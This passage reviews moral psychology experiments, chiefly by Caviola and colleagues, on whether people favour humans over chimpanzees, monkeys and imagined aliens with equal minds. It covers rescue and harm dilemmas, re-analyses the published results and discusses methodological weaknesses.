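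### A chimpanzee rescuer

To separate the two views, Caviola and colleagues changed the species of the rescuer. They told participants about relatively smart chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans who solve problems side by side in a facility. The two groups have comparable abilities, including a basic sense of right and wrong. An accident locks some of the humans and some of the chimpanzees inside, where scientists cannot reach them. Only one individual can get food to them, and that individual must decide whether to give it to the humans or the chimpanzees.

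This rescuer was a human in one version and a chimpanzee in the other. Participants said what the rescuer ought to do, first by picking one of the two groups and then on a 7-point scale, where 1 favored the rescuer's own species and 4 meant that both choices were equally right.

When participants had to pick, 79% said the human should feed the humans, and 60% said the chimpanzee should feed the chimpanzees. Nearly all of them would have told the chimpanzee to feed the humans if everyone were a pro-human absolutist, or told each rescuer to feed its own kind if everyone were a species-relativist. The researchers conclude that both views play a part.

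The forced choice overstates support for loyalty among chimpanzees, because indifferent people had to choose one of the options. On the 7-point scale, the average was 3.85 for the chimpanzee rescuer, not significantly different from neutral, and 2.90 for the human rescuer, a clear preference for the humans (d = 0.69).

These averages allow a rough estimate of how much each view contributes. Let r be the priority that people think any rescuer should give its own species, and let a be the extra priority they give to humans whoever is choosing. For the human rescuer, the two point the same way. For the chimpanzee they pull in opposite directions:

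- r + a = 4 − 2.90 = 1.10
- r − a = 4 − 3.85 = 0.15

Solving these gives r ≈ 0.6 and a ≈ 0.5, so the two contribute about equally. But some participants may have doubted that a chimpanzee with only a basic sense of right and wrong has any duty of loyalty to other chimpanzees. Their answers would lower the chimpanzee's score and inflate a, even if these participants did not think humans were worth more.

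The preference for humans was also much weaker here than in the first chimpanzee study, where the mean for similarly described individuals was 2.05. This may be because going without food seems less final than going without a cure, or because participants were judging someone else's decision.

The researchers recruited 503 people and excluded 109, an unusually large number. Most of those who failed the comprehension question thought they were judging whether a human or a chimpanzee is more moral. Of the 394 who remained, 226 had read about the human rescuer and 168 about the chimpanzee. If the two groups started at about the same size, the chimpanzee group lost roughly three times as many people, and those who were left may have differed from the other group in other ways. The researchers found the same pattern when they included everyone, which makes the uneven exclusions less worrying.

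### An alien rescuer

Making the rescuer an alien with a fully human-level mind avoids the doubt about whether the rescuer can have duties. In their next study, Caviola and colleagues brought back the Atlans, added another alien species called Bredlans, and described individual humans, Atlans and Bredlans as having equally advanced minds. They kept 214 of the 225 Americans they recruited. Of these, 104 judged what a human rescuer should do and 110 judged what an Atlan rescuer should do. Everyone considered the same three pairs.

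| Rescuer | Choice between | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second | Mean (4 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human and Atlan | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% | 2.85 |
| Atlan | Human and Atlan | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% | 4.53 |
| Human | Human and Bredlan | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% | 3.02 |
| Atlan | Human and Bredlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% | 3.74 |
| Human | Atlan and Bredlan | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% | 3.98 |
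| Atlan | Atlan and Bredlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% | 3.24 |

The Bredlans allow each view to be examined separately. When a human rescuer chooses between an Atlan and a Bredlan, neither view gives a reason to prefer one, and 95.2% of participants said to flip a coin. They evidently had no general objection to leaving a life to chance.

When an Atlan makes the same choice, only loyalty to its own species can favor the Atlan. The share who wanted the Atlan saved rose from 2.9% to 45.5%, which is strong evidence for species-relativism. (The paper's text gives 1.9% where its table has 2.9%, apparently a slip between columns.)

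An Atlan choosing between a human and a Bredlan has no fellow Atlan to be loyal to, so a preference for the human would be a sign of pro-human absolutism. Most people (71.8%) said the Atlan should flip a coin, while 20 people (18.2%) chose the human and 11 (10.0%) chose the Bredlan. The average leaned slightly toward the human (d = 0.22), but this reflects a difference of only nine people.

The choice between a human and an Atlan is a harder test of absolutism, because an Atlan rescuer would have to save the human over a member of its own species. Only 13.6% of participants thought it should. A consistent absolutist has to give this answer, so at most about one in seven participants fit that description. About three times as many, 40.1%, thought the Atlan should save the other Atlan.

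Caviola and colleagues do not estimate how much each view contributes to the preference, but we can estimate this from their averages. The Atlan's choice between an Atlan and a Bredlan gives r = 4 − 3.24 = 0.76. Its choice between a human and a Bredlan gives a = 4 − 3.74 = 0.26. If the two contributions add up, r and a should predict the other four averages.

| Rescuer and choice | Formula | Predicted distance from neutral | Observed distance |
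|---|---|---|---|
| Human, between human and Atlan | r + a | 1.02 toward the human | 1.15 |
| Human, between human and Bredlan | r + a | 1.02 toward the human | 0.98 |
| Atlan, between human and Atlan | r − a | 0.50 toward the Atlan | 0.53 |
| Human, between Atlan and Bredlan | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The predictions fit closely. They suggest that about three quarters of the preference for a human over an equally advanced alien is loyalty to one's own species, which people would also accept in an alien. The rest is a belief that everyone, including aliens, should put humans first. This split is imprecise because the confidence interval for *a* runs from almost zero to about half a point. Still, absolutism seems to matter less here than with the chimpanzee rescuer, where the two parts were about equal.

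Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may be less willing to extend species-relativism to animals or to species with simpler minds. They also suggest that people may value more advanced minds more highly, but this cannot explain the chimpanzee rescuer result, because the humans and chimpanzees in that case had comparable minds.

In this study, 55.8% of participants said a human rescuer should save the human over an Atlan, and 48.1% said the same for a Bredlan. The same people answered both questions, and the researchers described the two alien species' minds as equally advanced, so the difference is probably noise. Only around half of people, then, favor the human over an equally advanced alien, and nearly all the others are neutral. In the chimpanzee studies, only 19% to 27% were neutral when the minds were equal. Many people evidently do not see being non-human as a reason in itself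 for lower priority, which is also relevant to digital minds.

Caviola and colleagues overstate how dominant the neutral answer was when they write that flipping a coin was the most common response in all cases. Their table shows that 55.8% favored the human and 43.2% chose the coin in the case of a human rescuer choosing between a human and an Atlan. The statement could still be true of single points on the scale, if those who favored the human spread their answers over 1, 2 and 3. In the other five cases, the coin was the most common response either way.

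All of these judgments about aliens came from humans. Someone who thinks every species should be loyal to its own may still hope that the alien saves the human, and that hope may affect their answer. An American asked whom a French lifeguard should rescue might have the same difficulty. Some of what looks like absolutism could therefore be the participants' own loyalty. Caviola and colleagues raise a related possibility, that absolutism is mostly implicit and people would reject it if someone pointed it out to them.

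They also speculate about why people would hold both attitudes. Accepting that other species may favor their own can make a person look fair and excuse the same behavior in humans. Treating humans as more important outright can also win approval, because the audience is always human. The researchers say there is little direct evidence on such questions.

The researchers predicted that religious participants would be more inclined to think that everyone should put humans first, since several religions teach that humans have a special place in creation. They measured how central religion was to each person's life and also asked about affiliations such as Catholicism, but neither was significantly associated with the answers. They point out that Christian teaching, for example in the Catholic natural law tradition, does not necessarily rank humans above other rational species. The study could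 also have missed a modest link. With 110 people judging the Atlan rescuer, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.26, and a smaller chance of detecting a weaker one.

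## Harming a nonhuman to help a human

Loyalty justifies a good deal when someone is choosing whom to help, but much less when helping one individual means injuring another. A father may rescue his own daughter before a stranger's child, but he may not take that child's kidney to keep his daughter alive. The rescue dilemmas tested only decisions about whom to help.

McMahan makes a similar distinction. He accepts that a special relation, such as being someone's parent, can be a reason to treat that person more generously than others. But he thinks our basic reasons not to kill or harm individuals come from their own properties, which are the same whoever might harm them. On this view, even if sharing a species were a special relation (which he doubts), it could support saving a human before an alien but not injuring the alien for the human's sake.

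The bioethicist Baruch Brody defends animal research by arguing that we may favor our own species, much as we may favor our own family, nation or generation. Jeff Sebo replies in *The Discounting Defense of Animal Research* (2015) that none of the usual justifications for such favoritism applies to animal research. He thinks that, if anything, those justifications support favoring other species in some respects, because humans have long harmed them in laboratories.

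If people favor humans in rescue dilemmas mainly out of loyalty, their preference should weaken when helping the human requires harming a nonhuman. If they instead think nonhumans matter less, they should still be fairly willing to cause that harm. Most people accept farming and animal experiments, but animals differ from humans in both species and mental capacity, so these cases can't show which difference matters to people.

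### Killing ten to save a hundred

*Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies on harm with 4,662 participants in total. The title adapts a slogan that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed but did not fully endorse. On this view, we may sacrifice some animals whenever this does more good overall, but humans have rights that forbid sacrificing them even for a good end.

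In nearly all of these studies, participants judge whether it is right to harm a few individuals to save more of the same kind, not whether it is right to harm an animal for a human. In the main scenario, a rare virus is about to kill 100 pigs, and the only way to find a vaccine is to infect and kill 10 healthy pigs. Other participants read the same story about humans or another species. All participants rate the act from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right).

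In *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, Kahane and Caviola explain why they consider the crucial test to be one in which the victims and beneficiaries belong to the same species. Someone who would kill a pig to save a human may think that pigs have no protection against being used, or that they have some protection, which a human's greater importance overrides. Testing within a single species removes that difference in importance.

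Loyalty to humans, at least in its simplest form, gives a person a stronger reason to spare the ten but also a stronger reason to save the hundred. To illustrate, 301 participants in one of the studies considered killing one individual to save five others of the same kind, which were either their own brothers, human strangers, their own dogs or unfamiliar dogs. They felt far closer to their own dogs than to the strangers, yet rated killing one of their dogs as more acceptable than killing a stranger (4.22 against 3.04). Killing one brother to save five was rated 3.32, about the same as for strangers.

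When the researchers said nothing about minds, the average rating in the vaccine story was 2.85 for humans, 4.35 for chimpanzees and dogs, and 4.85 for pigs. When asked how many lives would have to be saved to justify killing ten humans, 65% of participants said that no number would be enough, compared with 30% for chimpanzees. These answers could still reflect a belief that humans think and feel more than animals, so two further studies reversed that difference.

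In one study, 233 Americans read about either chimpanzees in shelters or severely cognitively impaired patients in clinics. The chimpanzees could communicate, form relationships and, to a limited extent, plan ahead and make informed decisions. The patients were less intelligent than the chimpanzees. Both could feel physical and emotional pain. Participants rated the chimpanzees as much more capable thinkers than the patients and the two groups as about equally able to suffer. They still considered it more acceptable to kill ten chimpanzees to save a hundred (4.43) than to kill ten patients to save a hundred (3.47, d = 0.50).

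The other study tested a more extreme contrast with 201 participants. One group read about puppies with an extremely high capacity for happiness and pain, while the other read about patients in a persistent vegetative state, who were alive but had permanently lost the ability to feel anything. Participants again found killing the puppies more acceptable, with ratings of 3.80 for the puppies and 3.10 for the patients (d = 0.38).

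| Comparison | Animals | Humans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and humans, nothing said about minds | 4.35 | 2.85 | 1.50 |
| Chimpanzees and less intelligent patients | 4.43 | 3.47 | 0.96 |
| Dogs and humans, nothing said about minds | 4.35 | 2.85 | 1.50 |
| Very sentient puppies and patients who feel nothing | 3.80 | 3.10 | 0.70 |

When the animals were described as having the better minds, the gap was about a third smaller for chimpanzees and about half as large for dogs. These comparisons are rough because the samples and stories differed, but they suggest that beliefs about minds explain some of the ordinary gap and leave much of it unexplained.

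Participants said they would find it more unpleasant to harm the puppies than the patients, yet they judged killing the patients to be worse. This doesn't fit the researchers' own model, in which people condemn harm to humans more because they are more averse to it. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may give humans a special status just for being human, regardless of what those humans can feel.

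Not everyone accepted that the patients felt nothing, however. On a nine-point scale where 1 meant no suffering, participants rated the patients' suffering at 3.32 on average and the puppies' at 7.90, so a belief that the patients would suffer more is unlikely to explain the result. But the story did not rule out that the patients had grieving parents.

The results also don't show that people would kill a puppy to save a patient who feels nothing, because participants weren't asked about that case. They don't fit Nozick's slogan very well either. The average ratings for chimpanzees and puppies were close to the midpoint, meaning neither right nor wrong, whereas someone who only counted lives would have approved of sacrificing ten to save a hundred. Kahane and Caviola conclude that most people think animals have some protection against being sacrificed, but much less than humans have.

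### The same test with aliens

Caviola and colleagues also used the vaccine story with Atlans, this time varying the Atlans' minds in two ways. Some participants read about Atlans with language, culture and long-term plans, and others about Atlans that acted on impulse and instinct. In each case, the Atlans either could feel pleasure, pain and emotions or could feel none of these. The researchers recruited 812 people and kept the 625 who passed their checks.

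| Atlans' thinking | Can feel | Cannot feel |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Basic | 4.33 | 4.44 |

Participants rated killing the more intelligent Atlans as worse by a little under half a point. Whether the Atlans could feel made no detectable difference. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) had proposed that people judge moral standing by two independent cues, the capacity to feel and the complexity of a being's thinking and way of life. Caviola and colleagues suspect that the capacity to feel had no detectable effect partly because their description of Atlans without it ruled out pleasure, pain and emotion but not consciousness.

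This study had no human group, but the earlier vaccine study used the same story and scale. Its average for humans was 2.85, about a point below the 3.90 for Atlans who could think and feel much as humans do. This gap is about as large as the preference for a human over an equally advanced Atlan in the rescue dilemmas. Since the two groups came from separate studies, the match may be partly luck.

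### When the animals die for humans

In only one of the ten studies did participants judge harming animals to save humans. It told them nothing about minds, and all 142 participants judged four trades:

| Kill ten | To save a hundred | Mean | Said it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pigs | 1.83 | 4.2% |
| Humans | Humans | 4.12 | 51.4% |
| Pigs | Pigs | 5.04 | 80.3% |
| Pigs | Humans | 5.78 | 85.9% |

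Most participants approved of killing pigs whether it saved humans or other pigs, so who benefited made little difference. When the victims were human, the average rating was more than two points higher if their deaths saved humans instead of pigs. The short description did not make clear whether the ten would have survived otherwise, which may be why so many people accepted killing humans here.

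In the last study of their 2022 paper on putting humans first, Caviola and colleagues examined harming a member of one species to help a member of another with an equal mind. They recruited 271 Americans and kept 249. Each participant read about either monkeys or the Atlans, whose minds were typically basic, though a few individuals of each species again had advanced minds. Participants then judged two dilemmas, one between a human and a nonhuman with basic minds and one between a human and a nonhuman with advanced minds.

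For about half of the participants, these were rescue dilemmas like the earlier ones. The others imagined that the only way to help the human was by "actively harming" the Atlan or monkey. They answered on a scale from definitely not harming it to definitely harming it, with flipping a coin as the midpoint. People answered the basic and advanced dilemmas very similarly, so the researchers averaged the two. In the table, they reversed the harm scale so that a lower average always indicates favoring the human and 4 is neutral.

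| Nonhuman | Would save the human first | Mean | Would harm the nonhuman to help the human | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlan | 63.3% | 2.81 | 35.1% | 4.34 |
| Monkey | 81.8% | 2.09 | 57.0% | 3.36 |

About a third of participants would harm an alien to help a human with the same kind of mind, while over half would harm a monkey. In both cases, fewer people were willing to harm the nonhuman than to rescue the human first.

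That drop is what one would expect if loyalty justifies helping one's own kind but not hurting others for their sake. But the researchers point out that participants in the harm version could choose to do nothing, while both options in the rescue version required them to act. Many people are reluctant to cause harm even when doing nothing is just as bad. The researchers expect that participants would have protected the human much more strongly if they had been forced to harm either the human or the nonhuman.

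For the same reason, the 35.1% does not measure how much more people value humans than aliens. Someone who would never injure one individual to benefit another would refuse to harm the Atlan, but would also refuse to harm a human to help an Atlan. The study did not ask about that second case, so it cannot measure the gap. The harm question also left the injury and the benefit vague, so one participant may have imagined a broken arm and another a death.

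The researchers had predicted that the difference between monkeys and Atlans would be greater for harm than for rescue, because people accept so much harm to animals in real life. The difference was 0.98 points for harm and 0.72 for rescue, but this gap of 0.26 could easily be due to chance (the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 1.1). The study gives no good evidence that people are especially willing to harm animals, but it was too small to rule this out.

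### A bias against animals as such

Participants treated monkeys worse than Atlans whether the choice involved helping or harming, even though the researchers described the two species' minds in the same terms. Loyalty to humans cannot explain this, since neither species is human. If biological kinship counted, participants should have treated monkeys better than Atlans.

Caviola and colleagues propose that some people have a bias against animals in particular, beyond their preference for humans. To test two simpler explanations, perceived mental capacity and perceived similarity to humans, they asked participants about either a typical Atlan or a typical monkey. On a scale where a typical human's mental capacities scored 100, participants gave Atlans 43 on average and monkeys 40. For similarity to humans, they gave Atlans 45 and monkeys 46. Neither difference was statistically significant.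 But when participants rated how much they saw the being as an animal, from 1 to 7, monkeys averaged 6.50 and Atlans 4.28, a very large difference (d = 1.50).

So participants did not see the monkeys as much less intelligent or less like humans, but they did see them as more clearly animals. This is consistent with the proposed bias but does not establish it. The paper compares only the groups' averages, and does not report whether participants who saw a being more strongly as an animal also gave it lower priority. The ratings also covered only typical members, who had basic minds, so they do not show whether people accepted an advanced monkey as the equal of an advanced Atlan.

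The researchers call the finding exploratory and the evidence for it clearly weaker than for their other conclusions. They thought of the bias only after seeing signs of it in the earlier data, and the follow-up study was the only one they did not preregister. They also offer other explanations: people may feel a special obligation toward extraterrestrials, or may find it harder to imagine a brilliant monkey than a brilliant alien.

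Their own data count somewhat against the imagination explanation. A monkey with a basic mind is easy to imagine, so if difficulty imagining were the main reason, monkeys should have fared much worse than Atlans only when both had advanced minds. But in the harm dilemmas, the gap was 1.06 points for basic minds and 0.90 for advanced ones. In the rescue dilemmas, the gap was larger for advanced minds (0.92, compared with 0.51 for basic ones), but in the bigger alien study it was about 0.9 at both levels.

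It is harder to rule out that people feel an obligation toward aliens. A visitor from another planet is rare and arguably a guest, and people might also worry about offending the rest of its species. A fairer test might compare monkeys with an unfamiliar Earth creature that people don't think of as an animal, though such a creature may be hard to come up with.

The researchers suggest that the bias, if it is real, may come from habit, because people are used to treating animals, but not aliens, as inferior. They also speculate that it could have evolved, since animals have long been either predators or prey. There is no direct evidence for either idea.

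### Torture and killing

The vaccine stories are about killing. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, asked whether the gap between humans and animals depends on the kind of harm, comparing painless killing with torture that the victim survives. In all three of their experiments, the culprit harms the victim for fun or is simply a criminal, so nobody benefits.

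In the first, 149 people in the United States and Canada judged whether torture or killing was worse, on a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse). On average, those who read about animals rated torture as worse (3.00), while those who read about humans rated killing as worse (4.53; d = 0.79).

This reversal did not recur in the second experiment, in which 161 British students judged 11 kinds of human and 11 animals. On average, they rated torture as worse for both, but by a wider margin for the animals. They had no clear preference when judging an accountant, a CEO, a doctor or a teacher, but rated torture as clearly worse for a baby, a child and a person with a severe mental disability, much as they did for animals.

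The students also rated how well each being could think and how much it could feel. The more they thought a being could think, the worse killing it seemed compared with torturing it, and the more they thought it could feel, the worse torture seemed. Whether the victim was human still helped predict their judgments after accounting for both ratings.

That experiment used one scale for both harms, so it couldn't show whether being human made killing worse or torture less bad. The third experiment separated the two harms by assigning each of 163 students to judge either killings or torturings. The students saw every pairing of a person, an orangutan, a dog, an octopus, a cow, a pigeon and an ant. For each pair, they said which act was worse, which criminal was more evil, which one they would stop and which one deserved more punishment.

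Adding whether the victim was human greatly improved a model that used how much each victim could feel to explain people's judgments about killing. It did not improve the model for torture, where the data were about five times as likely under the model without species. Myers and colleagues conclude that species matters in its own right for killing but much less, if at all, for suffering.

Students still condemned torturing a person more than torturing an animal. In the published averages, the gap between the person and the average animal was about 0.8 points for torture and 1.0 for killing, so it depended only a little on the kind of harm. But the students' beliefs about feeling could explain more of the gap for one kind of harm than for the other.

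The researchers measured beliefs about minds instead of stipulating what the minds were like, so the problem of imperfect ratings that Westfall and Yarkoni describe could have inflated the effect of species on judgments about killing. This matters less for torture, where species had no additional effect even with imperfect ratings. A bigger weakness is that the third experiment had only one human victim, whom nearly everyone gave the highest possible rating for feeling. With so little variation, it is hard to separate the effect of being human from the effect of feeling a great deal.

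If the finding is right, the strong preference for humans in the life-and-death dilemmas may not extend to choices about pain. This is a guess, because no participant in these experiments chose between relieving a human's pain and relieving the pain of a nonhuman with an equal mind.

Philosophers disagree about whether pain should be an exception. Some hold that the reason not to make an innocent individual suffer is equally strong whatever the individual's moral status. McMahan, in *Suffering and Moral Status*, finds it plausible that the reason is weaker for beings with very limited minds. Most animals fall between such beings and persons, and he considers whether their suffering might therefore matter to an intermediate degree.

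## Whether participants believe the minds are equal

Telling participants that a human and a chimpanzee have the same mind does not guarantee that they believe it. They may agree with the statement and still imagine that the human understands death better or has more to lose. If many participants did this, part of the species-membership effect would be a preference for richer minds or longer lives.

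The first chimpanzee study is the best protected against this problem. Before seeing any dilemma, participants rated the mental capacities of all four kinds of individual on sliders from 0 to 100, and then how well each could feel pain. Under a preregistered rule, Caviola and colleagues excluded 41 people, about one in seven of those recruited, who rated a chimpanzee's mental capacities five or more points below those of the matching human. The rule did not exclude people who rated the chimpanzee above the human.

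The researchers aptly call these ratings comprehension checks, because a participant who has just read that two minds are exactly the same can set both sliders to 60 simply to show that they were paying attention. The sliders identify people who openly reject the equality, but they are worse at identifying people who rate the minds as equal without accepting that they are. Participants don't need to believe that such chimpanzees exist, but they do need to answer the dilemmas as if they did, and they may instead go back to their usual idea of a chimpanzee.

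Participants' answers suggest that they mostly did not ignore what they read about chimpanzees. Describing the chimpanzee at the higher level instead of the lower one moved the average answer by 0.45 points, almost as much as the same change did for the human (0.48). If participants had ignored the description, the effect for the chimpanzee should have been much smaller.

Participants could still have judged every chimpanzee's mind to be a fixed amount below its description, but that amount would have to be very large. The step from acting on impulse to planning, grieving and knowing right from wrong made a difference of about half a point, while the preference for the human at equality was about 1.9 points. If people weigh mental differences evenly, they would have to imagine a gap about four times as large as that step to explain the whole preference. This reasoning fails for anyone who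 thinks in thresholds. Someone who gives full moral status only to true moral agents could strongly favor the human because of a slight doubt that the chimpanzee is one.

### What excluding the doubters does

Caviola and colleagues suspected that some participants might rate chimpanzees' minds lower to justify valuing the animals so little. They removed those participants to measure how people set priorities without this reasoning.

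Removing them also changes the makeup of the sample. If the people who most want to put humans first are also the ones who refuse to believe a chimpanzee could have a humanlike mind, the remaining sample understates how strongly people in general favor humans. Keeping them would overstate the effect of species, because some of their preference comes from beliefs about minds. People who pass the check may also be more obliging than average, and so more willing to base their answers on the minds described.

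Calculations from the published numbers show that the exclusions did not create the majority favoring the human in either the first study or the second chimpanzee study. In the first study, 195 of the 250 remaining participants (78%) favored the human when both individuals had higher capacity. Among everyone recruited, the share would be 66% if none of the 46 excluded people favored the human and 81% if all of them did. The same calculation for the second chimpanzee study, with 55 exclusions, gives a range from 57% to 75%.

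Caviola and colleagues also reran the first study's analysis twice, once with nobody excluded and once with a stricter rule that also removed anyone who rated a chimpanzee's capacity for suffering five or more points below the human's. The pattern was the same both times. The stricter rule matters because the original one ignored the suffering ratings and could have kept participants who thought chimpanzees barely feel pain.

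The alien study didn't ask about individuals, only about the typical member of each species. That question still covers one pair described as having equal minds in each group. The pair had advanced minds for the advanced aliens (average 3.09) and basic minds for the basic aliens (2.77) and the monkeys (1.86). The human came out ahead in all three.

The question didn't cover the exceptional individuals, and the brilliant monkey is probably the hardest to believe in. If disbelief explained the results, people should have favored the human more strongly over a brilliant monkey than over an ordinary one when the human's mind matched the monkey's. Instead, they favored the human slightly less (2.06 against 1.86).

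### How people treat evidence of animal minds

People may also resist the stipulation that the minds are equal without meaning to. *Changing minds about minds* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,417 people in the United Kingdom, of how people revise their beliefs about animal minds when they receive new evidence.

In the basic task, participants rate from 0 to 100 how certain they are that pigs have a capacity such as empathy. They then get a hint that pigs do or do not have it, knowing that such hints are right two times out of three. After doing this for 16 capacities, they rate each one again.

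Because participants know how reliable the hints are, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence) gives the rating they should end up with. For someone who starts at 60 and gets a hint that pigs do have empathy, the calculation is:

(0.60 × 2/3) / (0.60 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 1/3) = 0.75

This person should move up to 75. After the opposite hint, they should move down to about 43.

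Participants rated the pig's mind too low, raising their ratings too little after favorable hints and lowering them too much after unfavorable ones. Vegetarians and vegans initially rated pigs higher than meat-eaters did (an average of 68 versus 62) but showed a similar bias. The errors were small, between 0.10 and 0.20 standard deviations.

In another of the studies, 406 meat-eaters estimated how often each kind of hint was right. They trusted the favorable hints more (74% against 66%), so distrust of those hints doesn't explain the slant. Given their own estimates, they revised their beliefs too little after a favorable hint.

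The last study is the most similar to the rescue experiments. Leach and colleagues told 600 people about the "trablans", an invented group on a remote Pacific island. Some participants read that trablans were surprisingly intelligent animals, and others read that they were surprisingly unintelligent humans. The two groups started with similar beliefs about what trablans could do (averages of 63 and 65) and then received the same kinds of hint.

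| Hint | Error for animals | Error for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Trablans have the capacity | Stopped short by 0.19 | Stopped short by 0.04 (not significant) |
| Trablans lack the capacity | Went too far by 0.34 | Went too far by 0.18 |

The errors are measured in standard deviations. Given the same evidence, people thought less of the animals' minds than of the humans'. That kind of bias could make participants doubt a statement that two minds are equal.

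People also have to remember what they read. Leach, Sutton and colleagues report nine memory experiments with 3,162 participants in *Are We Smart Enough to Remember How Smart Animals Are?* In the first, 254 meat-eaters spent at least four minutes reading an article about either dogs or pigs. The article contained eight findings suggesting that the animal had a mind, such as using a stick to fish out food, and eight suggesting that it lacked one, such as failing to recognize itself in a mirror. After a filler task of about two minutes, participants wrote down everything they could recall.

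Participants who read about dogs recalled more of the findings for a mind than against one (d = 0.24), while those who read about pigs recalled both about equally. The same difference appeared between pigs in a sanctuary and pigs bound for slaughter, and between invented animals kept as pets and ones hunted for food. Meat-eaters' recall was therefore biased in favor of animals they were told people cared for, but not clearly biased against animals people eat.

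In the third experiment, 293 people retook the memory test after seven days, and their recall no longer leaned toward findings in favor of a mind. When unsure whether they had read a statement, they were more inclined to say yes if it denied the animal a mind (d = 0.35). In the last three experiments, the researchers induced memories biased against animal minds, and participants then judged the animals to be less mentally sophisticated.

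Forgetting is probably not much of a problem in the rescue studies, because participants choose within minutes of reading about the minds. It would matter more for an article about clever pigs that was meant to have a lasting effect on readers.

Doubt is a more serious concern. The trablan result suggests that people who read the same sentence about a human and a chimpanzee will, on average, believe a little less of it about the chimpanzee. Their answers would then lean toward the human for a reason that has to do with minds, and the researchers would count it as an effect of species. But the slant was modest even with hints that were wrong a third of the time, and a flat statement that two minds are exactly the same leaves less room for it. (Doubt is a far bigger problem when the being is digital.)

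In both sets of experiments, the biases had little or no relation to moral concern for the animals. If that holds generally, slight doubt that the minds are equal should not much affect whom people save. This evidence is weak, though, because most participants said that harming pigs was very wrong (averages of 5.9 out of 7 for meat-eaters and 6.6 for vegetarians and vegans in the first belief studies), which left little variation for the biases to explain.

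### Other differences between the two lives

A participant who fully accepts that the minds are equal may still imagine that the lives are not. Caviola and colleagues' scenarios settle some of these differences and leave others open:

| Possible difference | What the scenarios do about it |
|---|---|
| Capacity to suffer | The first chimpanzee study describes it as equal, and participants rated it |
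| Finer mental abilities, such as better moral judgment | The instructions call the capacities exactly the same and mention moral judgment |
| Infecting others | The first chimpanzee study makes the disease non-contagious |
| Years left to live and future prospects | Nothing |
| Grieving family and friends | Nothing |
| Other effects on people, such as fear or danger | Nothing |

Caviola and colleagues consider whether participants saw differences in finer mental abilities. A participant might think that humans are better at moral judgment and chimpanzees at practical reasoning, judge the two equal overall, and then give more weight to morality. The researchers think this is unlikely, given their wording and because the humans in the first study were impaired. But they suggest that future studies test whether people believe even severely impaired humans have some subtle ability that chimpanzees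 lack.

From the alien study onward, the researchers replaced the medicine with general wording about saving a life, treating an illness or relieving pain, hoping to reduce such side issues. This removes some details that might distract participants, but leaves them to fill in more for themselves. For example, they will think about how many years each individual has left if they picture a rescue from death, but have little reason to if they picture a painkiller.

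Real chimpanzees have shorter lives than people, and a human patient probably has parents, friends or children who would grieve. Singer made his imagined infant an orphan so that no parents would grieve, but none of these studies did anything similar. Participants read that the chimpanzees could form relationships as complex as humans can, but they could not tell from this whether the chimpanzees had anyone who would miss them.

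Deaths can also affect people who never knew the victim. *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, describes a painless murder that frightens everyone who hears about it and makes people trust one another less. Such effects matter most for the dilemmas about harm. They could also affect choices about rescue, if participants worry about living in a society where a doctor might pass over a human patient. Chimpanzees with human minds could be frightened by such news too, but there would be far fewer of them.

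People value severely impaired humans above animals with equal or greater capacities, which Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) count as support for speciesism in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*. The finding counts against explanations based on individual mental capacity. But someone who ignores species and saves whoever has more relatives or more years ahead would make the same choice.

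### What changing the rescuer rules out

None of the studies held lifespan or family constant, but the study with an alien rescuer limits how much these factors can explain. Participants might favor a human over a Bredlan because they assume that the human will live longer, would leave a grieving family or secretly has the better mind. Those assumptions don't depend on who does the rescuing, so participants who hold them should also tell an Atlan to save the human.

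When the Atlan was choosing, most participants did not favor the human, and the average preference for the human was only about a quarter as large. Hidden assumptions about the human's mind or life, together with any belief that humans simply matter more, can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the preference. This estimate is imprecise, and the true share could be as high as about half.

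Unstated differences could explain more of the preference for humans over chimpanzees than over Bredlans, because in the study with a chimpanzee rescuer, a little under half of the preference for the humans seemed to apply whoever was rescuing. A larger role for such differences makes sense, since people know that real chimpanzees have shorter lives and simpler minds, but know nothing about Bredlans.

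The comparison could still miss the effect of the victim's grieving family if participants think that a human rescuer should care about the family but an Atlan need not. But caring more about human families than alien ones is itself a kind of loyalty to humans.

### Whether the scenarios are too strange

Nobody has met a chimpanzee that grieves over its plans, let alone an Atlan, so answers about them may reveal little about how people treat real animals. Caviola and colleagues accept that this is a limitation of some of their studies. They reply that most of the key effects also appeared in the studies with more realistic beings, meaning the first chimpanzee study and another that they call "Study 3c". (There is no Study 3c, and they presumably mean the one with the chimpanzee rescuer.)

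This reply works well for the basic preference. The share favoring an equally capable human was 78% in the first chimpanzee study, 70% when the chimpanzees could have minds beyond any human's, and roughly half when the nonhumans were advanced aliens. If strangeness were creating the preference, the preference should have grown as the scenarios became stranger. Strangeness might even weaken it, since people who have no settled view about aliens may find it easy to say "flip a coin". The studies differ in other ways too, but this pattern doesn't suggest that the unrealistic scenarios exaggerate how much people favor humans.

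The reply works less well for the explanations of the preference. The evidence against the species-typical capacity view comes entirely from the Atlans, because no known animal species has typical members who think as well as people. The best evidence on loyalty also comes from aliens, and the more realistic version with a chimpanzee rescuer gave a less clear result.

Caviola and colleagues also argue that participants have some practice in imagining clever apes and aliens, which are common in fiction and film, often in stories that involve a moral choice. They add that much research on moral judgment relies on scenarios about runaway trolleys, which are hardly more realistic. Finally, they say that their checks, especially those in the chimpanzee studies and the final study on harm, suggest that participants saw the intelligent animals as the humans' mental equals. The harm study does not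 support this, because its ratings covered only typical monkeys and Atlans, which had basic minds.

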